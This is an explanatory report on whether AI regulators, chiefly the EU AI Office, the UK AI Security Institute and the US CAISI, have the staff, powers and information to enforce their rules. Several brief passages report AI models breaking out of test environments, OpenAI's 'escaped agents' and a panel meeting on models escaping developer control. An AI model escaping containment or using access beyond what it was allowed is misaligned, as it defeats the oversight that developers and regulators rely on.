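# Regulatory capacity and whether AI regulators can enforce their rules

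## What regulatory capacity is and how to judge it

Regulatory capacity is the expertise, staff, money and access to information that a regulator needs to monitor and enforce its rules. Political scientists use the term to explain why agencies with similar legal backing get different results. Regulatory capacity is one part of state capacity, which *Competent Bureaucracy* (2026), a paper on reforming US agencies, describes as agencies' ability to turn political goals into results.

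The European Union made this a practical question for artificial intelligence when it adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in 2024. The Act puts duties on providers, the companies that develop AI models or systems and put them on the market. Some duties concern general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products. Providers of the most capable of these models have extra duties, because the models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, the potential for large-scale harm. Other rules concern high-risk systems, meaning AI used in fields that the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or medical devices. These duties will constrain a company that would rather not comply only if some public body can find out what the company is doing and act on it.

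### Where the concept comes from

Bach and Newman (2005), in *Even Giants Need a Club*, defined regulatory capacity as the ability of a country or bloc to "formulate, monitor, and enforce" rules for its own market. They wanted to know why some jurisdictions get foreigners to follow their rules. They argued that a large market, the standard explanation, gives a regulator something to threaten with, but that the threat is only as strong as the chance that violators will be caught and punished.

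Bach and Newman's securities case is the more informative of the two they studied. Between 1983 and 1991, US stock markets went from almost five times the size of the main European ones to less than twice, yet US regulators were exporting their rules over the same period. Bach and Newman credit the expertise and growing powers of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Two cases cannot establish a general law, but the timing suggests that market size is not the whole explanation. Bach and Newman (2007) later used the same idea to explain Europe's growing influence over global rules.

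They divide capacity into expertise, coherence (one body clearly in charge, with no rivals) and statutory authority to sanction. They multiply the scores, so a zero on any one makes the total zero. This definition is wider than the one at the top of this section because it includes legal powers, which are what the law allows a regulator to demand, order or punish, whether or not it has the means to do so. It is better to keep capacity and legal powers separate, because a parliament can grant a power in one vote, but a team that can examine an advanced AI model takes much longer to assemble.

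Lodge and Mennicken (2017), in *Capacity in regulation*, give another reason for the separation: regulators with similar statutory powers have performed rather differently. Building on Martin Lodge's earlier work with Kai Wegrich, they distinguish four capacities:

- analytical: diagnosing and forecasting developments
- delivery: organising the regulatory process
- oversight: monitoring and enforcing
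- coordination: bringing dispersed agencies and interested parties together

An AI regulator could easily have some of these capacities without the others. A unit of good researchers may understand how models are likely to develop but have nobody who can take a case all the way to a fine that survives legal challenge.

Weak capacity also affects the legislature. In the model of Huber and McCarty, in *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, an official attempts an action *a*, but the outcome is *a* − ω, where ω is a random error somewhere between −Ω and Ω. A large Ω means an incompetent bureaucracy. Everyone dislikes outcomes in proportion to the square of their distance from the one they want, so a politician whose preferred outcome is *x* expects a payoff of

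−(*x* − *a*)² − Ω²/6.

The second term, which Huber and McCarty call the efficiency loss, falls on everyone, whatever their politics, and it quadruples when the maximum error doubles. Error also weakens officials' incentive to comply with the law. Politicians see only results, so an official who tries to follow the law may fail and be punished, while one who ignores it may produce a legal result by luck. Legislators then have to write looser statutes, and they gain less from passing them.

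In *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform*, Huber and McCarty (2004) add that politicians with a weak bureaucracy have little incentive to repair it either, so the weakness persists. The AI Act does not fit this theory well. EU legislators passed the Act in 2024, when member states still had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce it, so legislatures apparently do sometimes pass a law before the enforcers are chosen.

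### Four reasons why a rule goes unenforced

Missing capacity is only one explanation for an idle rule, and more staff will not cure the others.

Sometimes a regulator lacks the legal power to enforce its rules. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Gao 2026, *EU AI Regulation Enters the Stage of Real Enforcement*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Hiring more engineers would not have let the Commission issue fines under those rules any sooner.

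The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has the opposite problem, a shortage of capacity. It has the legal power to inspect workplaces and penalise violations, but it and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the millions of workplaces they oversee, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024).

Political will is harder to observe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, described criticism of the Commission over both the pace and the resourcing of its AI Act enforcement. An agency that moves slowly despite having the staff may lack the will, while one without staff has no choice. But a shortage of staff can also result from a lack of political will, since a government that dislikes a rule can withhold resources from the body that enforces it. Lodge and Mennicken point out that people who complain of red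 tape may want regulators to be short of resources.

Finally, the rule may not cover the conduct. The AI Omnibus, the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, postponed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Until then, even an authority with skilled staff cannot hold the provider of a badly built hiring system to those duties.

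### Five questions to ask of a regulator

Once it is clear that a rule covers the conduct, five questions show whether a given body can enforce it.

1. Does the body have the powers? The statute should let it demand documents, examine the product, order changes or withdrawal, and impose a penalty.
2. Does it have enough staff with the right skills? A headcount means little until one sets it against the number of companies and the difficulty of the work.
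3. Does it have the money? Lodge and Mennicken count the stability of funding as well as its level.
4. Can it get information without relying on the company's word?
5. Is it free and willing to act? Ministers may lean on it, or it may have come to serve the industry it oversees (regulatory capture), for example because it depends on that industry for staff or information.

The questions about staff, money and information measure capacity itself. Bach and Newman's multiplication applies at least roughly to all five questions, so a regulator with superb engineers but no power to demand anything cannot enforce its rules. One should also ask the questions about each regulator separately, because a country's general reputation is a poor guide. Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Institutional Capacity for Policy Implementation*, a World Bank paper, that measures of institutional capacity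 vary within countries.

Regulators were already short of skills before the AI Act existed. In interviews for The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), staff at UK regulators of different sizes and fields described gaps in knowledge and skills, tight resources and difficulty attracting and keeping talent.

The information question may be the hardest of the five to satisfy. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine 2012), testimony to a US House subcommittee, gives an example. OSHA requires companies to keep logs of injuries. In the late 1980s it imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. Presumably the earlier logs had left out many injuries, and a regulator that trusted them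 would have badly misjudged how dangerous the industry was.

In a similar case involving AI, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Gao reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

### How capacity deters

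Capacity changes what companies do because it changes their odds of getting caught. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person breaks a rule when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. If *Y* is the income from the offence, *f* the fine, *p* the probability of conviction and *U* the value the offender places on money, the expected utility of offending is

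*p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*).

For a risk-neutral company, which cares only about the average outcome, this reduces to *Y* − *pf*. The expected penalty, *pf*, is the chance of being caught and sanctioned times the fine.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its global turnover. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If the provider saves €50 million by breaking a rule and has a 2% chance of receiving that fine, the expected penalty is €12 million and it comes out €38 million ahead on average. Under the same law, a 40% chance raises the expected penalty to €240 million and leaves the provider €190 million behind on average. It breaks even when the chance of the fine is about 8.3%.

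In principle, a larger fine can make up for a weak regulator. Becker showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch almost none of them and impose enormous fines on those few, because detection uses up resources while a fine only transfers money. But the AI Act caps fines. If this company had a 2% chance of being caught, it would take a €2.5 billion fine to deter it, more than four times the maximum. The regulator therefore has to raise the chance of catching offenders, which costs money, mostly for wages. Becker cites an estimate that pay made up 85–90% of US police costs.

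The probability of a penalty is the product of the probabilities of several steps. Suppose the regulator has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of three steps: detecting a breach, proving it and defending the fine in court. The overall chance is then 12.5% and the expected penalty is €75 million, so the company should comply. If the detection team loses some good people and its chance falls to 30%, the expected penalty drops to €45 million and breaking the rule pays again.

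This calculation is crude. It overstates the deterrent by assuming that every fine is the maximum, but it also omits several things that make companies more careful than it predicts. Many companies obey a rule because it is the law, and Becker's fuller model has a catch-all variable for such differences. An order to withdraw a product from the EU market might also cost a company far more than 3% of turnover.

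Reputation also affects compliance. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found that one OSHA press release about a violator improved compliance at other facilities as much as 210 additional inspections would have. The evidence suggested that employers feared their workers' reaction. Still, bad publicity and withdrawal orders usually depend on somebody discovering the breach, so they supplement capacity more than they replace it.

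### Does inspection change behaviour?

The best evidence comes from workplace safety. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that had not been chosen. To avoid the problem with company logs, they counted injuries using workers' compensation claims. Injury rates at the chosen workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the controls (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and injury costs fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). In his testimony, Levine said the decline lasted at least five years, the longest period they studied. They found no sign of harm to jobs, sales or business survival.

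Levine called this study a randomised controlled trial, but the US Department of Labor disagreed in its review and seems to be right. The researchers did not know the full pool from which the regulator had drawn its names, so they built a comparison group by matching. The department rated the causal evidence as moderate.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a federal follow-up that used a true lottery, reported that each OSHA inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. According to the funder, Arnold Ventures, the analysis the team had specified in advance showed a smaller reduction of 4% at the establishments OSHA actually inspected, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Part of the gap is probably because OSHA later inspected 24% of the comparison group too, which would dilute the measured effect.

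*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled the wider literature and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 3% to 43%). Much of that literature is observational, so a true reduction of between 4% and 10% seems a safer estimate.

The general point that a visit from a competent inspector can change what a firm does applies to AI too, but the size of the effect does not carry over. Injuries are common, easy to count, and on record with an insurer separate from the employer, whereas the disasters that the systemic-risk rules aim to prevent are rare, and no insurer counts near misses. The California firms also averaged 34 employees, and their inspectors had decades of practice.

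The bottleneck also differs. OSHA cannot reach most of its workplaces. There are few enough leading model providers for a regulator to examine them all, but it might not recognise a violation. National authorities that oversee AI in hiring or education will be closer to OSHA's position, with far more systems than inspectors. The federal study is encouraging for them because it found that better targeting could have averted up to twice as many injuries.

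### Who enforces the AI Act

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Act splits enforcement between the EU and its member states. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority over the rules on general-purpose models. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

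National authorities oversee most AI systems. Each member state must designate a market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market and can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. It must also designate a notifying authority, which appoints the independent bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale. Other regulators may check systems in special fields such as finance and law enforcement. A board of member-state representatives, a scientific panel and a forum of interested parties give advice.

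Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, gave Brussels somewhat more enforcement power by expanding the AI Office's role. By Bach and Newman's criterion of coherence, the arrangement for models is stronger because a single office is responsible for them. Enforcement for most other AI systems depends on authorities in 27 countries, and Marcelin reports researchers' concern that it will be uneven.

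Britain and the United States have no equivalent. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, test advanced models, but neither enforces a statute of this kind. They are still worth studying on the question of staff because they have had to hire the sort of people an AI regulator needs.

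## Hiring technical staff, and what the UK and US institutes show

A regulator of advanced AI has to find out what a model can do and judge whether the company's account of it is right. Its main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of a model's abilities or safeguards. An evaluation might test whether a model can break into a computer network, or how much it would help somebody trying to make a biological weapon.

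Testing models well is difficult. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, described the work when it estimated what CAISI's tasks would cost. A model's score increasingly depends on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, so testers have to try different set-ups to find the one that brings out its full ability. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it passed by brute force or failed only because the question was faulty. Nobody has a good test yet for some dangers, such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that somebody has planted in a model.

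Computing power matters too. The UK AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An official who does not know this could be reassured by a low hacking score in a company's safety report when the company had simply stopped the test early.

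Reading safety documentation therefore takes much the same knowledge as running the tests, since the reader has to notice what is missing. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, describes "information capture", in which a company overwhelms the regulator with complex material or shares only the evidence that suits it. Few people can recognise when this is happening, because most of those with hands-on experience of the leading models got it at the companies that build them. The regulator has to hire from the firms it oversees, or at least compete with them for staff.

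### Pay, speed, nationality and location

According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in autumn 2025, the AI Office was advertising salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax. Technical staff at the top AI companies could easily earn seven-figure packages. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales left little room to attract people from the private sector.

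Britain and the United States pay more, though still far less than the companies. The Institute for Progress based its estimates for CAISI on a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal pay scale in Washington, and expected senior researchers to need more under special hiring rules. In 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advertisement offered £230,000 to £240,000. Its *Director AISI* advertisement offered much less, £100,000 to £162,500, although the director heads the institute. Even the chief research officer's salary is only a little over $300,000, less than a third of a seven-figure package.

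No public body will outbid industry on pay. But the UK AISI has hired over 100 technical staff, so some good people evidently will take a large pay cut for the work. The other obstacles to hiring may deserve more attention than pay, because governments can remove them at little cost.

One of these is delay. Hiring at the AI Office took several months in 2025, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser, who evaluates general-purpose models, closed in December 2024. That post and the post of head of the safety unit were still empty in autumn 2025, though the European Commission had filled the adviser's post by July 2026. The UK AISI faced a similar problem and took it in 2024 to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring. The regulator's *Supporting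 urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says the institute wanted some of the most heavily recruited people in their fields, who had firm expectations of how an employer would treat them. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, told Transformer that its freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy let it act like a startup inside government.

Nationality rules shrink the pool further. The AI Office could hire only EU citizens and was also under informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said the pool of European AI talent was already very small, and that many had left for the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The AI Security Institute can hire almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor visas, but its non-technical recruits must meet ordinary civil service rules.

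The AI Office attracted some strong people, including researchers from Oxford and Google and one from the UK AISI. At least two of its staff moved to the UK AISI in 2025. Uuk found it hard to understand why the AI Office was less ambitious than the UK AISI, which has no law to enforce.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the UK institute in November 2023. It began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and by August 2025 it had about 250 staff, some 90 of them technical. It had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the 2025–26 annual report of its parent department, DSIT. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that in October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million.

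The institute's tests have produced results that governments could use. In April 2026 it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before, techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reported. Ministers wrote to British business leaders to warn them about the threat. In a House of Lords exchange in June, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said that few bodies besides the institute had been able to examine Mythos and the related Claude Fable before their release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the safety documentation Anthropic published for those two models, and OpenAI for GPT-5.6, lists several vulnerabilities that the UK AISI found and none from CAISI.

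All of this depends on the companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. If a British statute had required companies to share models, the White House could still have made the request, but a company that agreed would have broken the law in a market where it sells.

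The Labour Party promised such a statute in its 2024 manifesto, which committed a Labour government to binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* quotes the manifesto and complains that the government has yet to deliver this regulation. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent but did not require it, and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute has most of what counts as regulatory capacity, but it lacks legal powers and secure access to information.

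### CAISI and the Federal Trade Commission

CAISI has good people too, but it has much less money and has had a bad year. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Commerce Department, and in 2026 it was renamed CAISSI. According to NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The page lists no enforcement powers.

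Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. A loan from a federal technology fund raised CAISI's total to about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year. Transformer reported in the summer that the UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff, which would put CAISI at around 80 people or fewer. CAISI's staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment at OpenAI, and Transformer wrote that the team is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

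That talent did not give CAISI influence. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to reports that a US senator raised in a letter to two White House officials (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November the head of NIST was still filling in, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Some people hoped this would bring the centre more prominence and money,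 while critics feared that the White House would mute findings that the industry disliked.

CAISI had apparently tested Fable or Mythos only days before the government imposed export controls on both models, but Transformer concluded that its evaluations had little effect on the decision. More staff would not have changed that, because the problem is a lack of political will and of any legal standing for the centre. The administration stopped CAISI from publishing in the same year that it sought to expand the centre's capacity by asking Congress for $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year.

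Several federal bills would help with the money and the standing:

- The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether it should leave NIST and gain new authorities.
- The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license independent auditors, whom the leading developers would have to hire. Companies could still ignore the auditors' recommendations.
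- A Senate bill, which Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) summarises, would create the centre in statute and extend NIST's special authority to hire technical experts to 2035, with most of the work remaining voluntary.

As described, none of the three would let CAISI order a company to hand over a model. Any bill that does not pass before January will have to start again in the new Congress, when Democrats take the majority (Dille, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, 2026). For now, the government relies on a voluntary testing framework that the White House finalised in August and had not made public by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

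The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testimony. A company cannot turn down a subpoena as it could a CAISI test. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) by Axios. The FTC used its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices, so it needed no new AI law.

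The FTC can probably use that power more easily against a company that misdescribes its safeguards than against one that is honest about releasing a dangerous model. To prove that a safety claim was false, the FTC may also have to show how the model behaves, which takes a team of testers like CAISI's. CAISI could lend the FTC its testers, but companies that now share models voluntarily would then have good reason to stop, because the results could be used in a case against them.

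### Borrowed expertise and the risk of capture

A regulator that cannot hire enough specialists can bring them in temporarily. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive for the US government, and that the most current knowledge is outside government. It recommends arranging in advance to call on outside experts in a crisis. This makes sense for emergencies but would work less well for routine supervision, where the regulator needs people who remember what a company told it last year.

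Outside evaluators can do some of the routine testing, but the company usually picks them, and an evaluator who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. This overlooks the two government institutes, though they also test at the company's invitation. The federation proposes an independent clearing house that would accredit evaluators and provide funding, so that they no longer depend on the companies they assess.

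Secondments bring industry staff into government for a limited time. Von Knebel reports conflicting evidence on whether the prospect of a job in industry makes regulators more lenient. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which suggests that they value competence more than leniency. But commissioners who later joined industry became more supportive of it during their final year in office. Both could be true if officials are tempted mainly when they have a particular job in view. In that case, keeping departing officials away from decisions about their next employer would make more sense than banning such moves, since a ban would put off people whom regulators are struggling to recruit.

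Expert panels, such as the scientific panel that advises on the AI Act, are cheap and quick to set up, but their advice depends heavily on who sits on them. The EU's earlier High-Level Expert Group on AI had four ethicists among its 52 members. Von Knebel says the group dropped its proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and citizen surveillance in favour of what industry representatives called a "positive vision".

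Several regulators can also share one pool of experts. In 2022, the Alan Turing Institute proposed a hub for UK regulators, based at a politically independent institution, that would train staff, build shared tools and lend people out. Of all these arrangements, it gives industry the least influence. But the regulators the institute's researchers interviewed said existing joint forums lacked stable funding. A shared expert also cannot work on everybody's case at once. A hub suits a medical or employment regulator that occasionally needs an AI specialist better than it suits an office that examines advanced models all year.

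Partnerships with AI companies carry the most obvious risk. The UK government is putting £100 million into a new AI biosecurity laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic will together supply up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). If they supply the full amount, they will have contributed twice as much as the state to a laboratory that may have to criticise them.

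People also move between government and AI companies. Sunak, who founded the UK AISI, became a senior adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA, the official committee that vets such appointments, considered the risks in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funder. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister. Several of the UK AISI's leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

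Defenders of hiring from industry reasonably reply that a regulator with many former AI company employees is safer than one that has to ask the companies to explain things, because an ignorant regulator is easier to capture. Von Knebel finds that understaffed regulators rely more heavily on the companies for information and even for staff. His example is Boeing, which lobbied for the right to certify its own work. Serious safety faults went undetected, and the arrangement contributed to the 737 MAX disasters.

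The UK AISI's record is some evidence that staff hired from industry can stay independent, since former employees of the leading companies found dozens of vulnerabilities in those companies' models. But this is a fairly easy test of independence, because a company wants to hear about flaws it can fix before release. Capture would show when a finding has serious consequences for the company, such as a delayed launch, and neither institute has the power to impose consequences of that kind.

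### How many people the job takes

Perhaps a small team of excellent people is enough, since only a few companies build the most capable models. The UK AISI tested more than 30 models in about two and a half years with roughly 100 technical staff. Teams can also share tools, and several other national institutes already use Inspect, the UK AISI's free evaluation software. The Institute for Progress expects most of the engineering to come early, because a test can run for many years once somebody has built it. That seems optimistic, because a test stops being informative once every new model passes it.

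The think tank's cost estimates give a rough idea of the smallest workable staff. It put the cost of an employee at about $350,000 a year including overheads, added 10% for other costs, and then added 18% of that total for contractors and computing, which comes to roughly $454,000 per employee. At that rate, CAISI's $15 million would pay for about 33 people, the $26 million the think tank thought necessary for a minimal version would pay for about 57, and the $84 million for a fully equipped one would pay for about 185. Less than $6 million of that $84 million would go on computing, which looks low given the UK AISI's warning about cheap tests.

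These figures cover only testing and advice, so a body that enforces rules would also need lawyers and investigators. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the AI Office needed at least 200 people in its safety and compliance units alone. The number of companies is a poor guide to the workload, because each company keeps releasing new models and each model needs testing for several dangers.

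A small team is also vulnerable to departures. If five of 33 people leave for an AI company, the regulator loses 15% of its staff and perhaps its only expert on a particular danger. A team of about 100 technical specialists, plus lawyers, is probably enough to examine the handful of leading developers properly, provided the law guarantees it access to their models.

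## Whether the EU AI Office can investigate and sanction a model provider

Unlike the British and American institutes, the AI Office has a law that obliges companies to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes and impose fines. By early December it had publicly used only its power to demand documents. Using the other powers would require several kinds of specialist, because each stage of a case needs different skills and can fail for different reasons.

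### How a case starts

Almost anyone can alert the AI Office to a possible problem. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a complaint tool for the AI systems that the Office supervises, a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with providers, and another for companies that build products on somebody else's model. The whistleblower channel is probably the most useful for systemic risk, because outsiders rarely see how a company tests or guards a model. Office staff still have to read the tips and know enough about the technology to distinguish serious reports from those motivated by a grudge.

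The scientific panel can also send the Commission an alert about a model, with the facts and its reasons, if a simple majority of its members agrees. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced in June that the Commission had appointed the panel's 60 independent experts for two-year terms. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert lets the Commission request information, evaluate the model and ask for measures. It can also lead the Commission to designate the model as carrying systemic risk. A third of the panel's members can authorise a request for information.

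The panel gives the Office expertise that it could not afford to employ full-time. But most members work in academia, according to the European Commission, and they depend on the companies or the Office for unpublished information. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about models escaping their developers' control. Experts cannot raise an alert about an incident that nobody has reported, and according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, those at the meeting were concerned that many such escapes may go unreported.

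### Asking for information

Article 91 of the Act lets the Office require a provider to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on its models. The Office sent its first requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how the leading developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

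Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, says the document titled "Simple request for information" was less simple than its title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55, which sets out their extra duties. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules. It picked companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions.

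A good request takes a lawyer who can phrase questions the company cannot evade and an engineer who knows what records the company is likely to have. If the company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the maximum fine for this as 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 of the Act sets the same 3% ceiling as for other breaches.

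Few companies are likely to ignore a request when the penalty is that high. The greater danger is that they will answer selectively, since the most demanding duties depend largely on what providers declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The Future Society and other groups have asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example about how much computing power a company used or how its models scored in tests.

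### Testing the model

If the answers do not settle the matter, or if the panel has sent an alert, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API, the interface other software uses to reach a model, and can ask for the source code. Evaluation requires enough computing power for long tests and people who can bring out a model's full ability.

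The Office has some technical experts. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, works on the verification and control of AI systems. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also helps, and Anthropic has offered it access to Mythos. However, Christoph thinks very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the leading models, which would limit outside help.

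An evaluation can show that a model is able to break into a server today, but not whether the company took proper care during a test last summer. Establishing that would depend on logs, internal messages and what employees remember. Articles 91 to 93 do not give the Office power to search a company's premises, so it would have to request this evidence and would need investigators who notice when something is missing.

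### Orders, fines and appeals

Under Article 93 the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the worst cases it can make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned recalls publicly on 11 September 2026, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's escaped agents.

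An order of this kind requires engineers who can identify which change would reduce the danger, and it can fail if they choose the wrong one. A recall works much better on a model that runs only on its developer's servers. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), copies will stay on other people's computers whatever the Commission orders.

The provider can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding before closing the case. This procedure, which resembles one in EU competition law, suits a small office because it saves years of litigation, but someone must then check that the company keeps its promises. Christoph warns that other providers will draw conclusions if the first dialogues end in vague assurances.

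Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The Commission must show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and it must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to reply. Lawyers do most of the work at this stage, but they need evaluators who can defend their results against the company's experts.

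The company can then go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission could lose if its technical evidence is weak or it made a procedural mistake. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), the Commission planned detailed rules of procedure for cases about models, drawing on the EU's two main laws on digital platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The AI Omnibus also put some AI systems under the Office. The equivalent rules for AI systems were still a draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* asked for better protection of people who give the Commission information.

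The Commission has defended competition decisions for years, and the AI Office can presumably borrow some of its lawyers, but evaluators will be much harder to borrow. A provider may have replaced the model several times before a court rules, so any order to reduce a present danger has to come well before the fine.

### How many people the Office has

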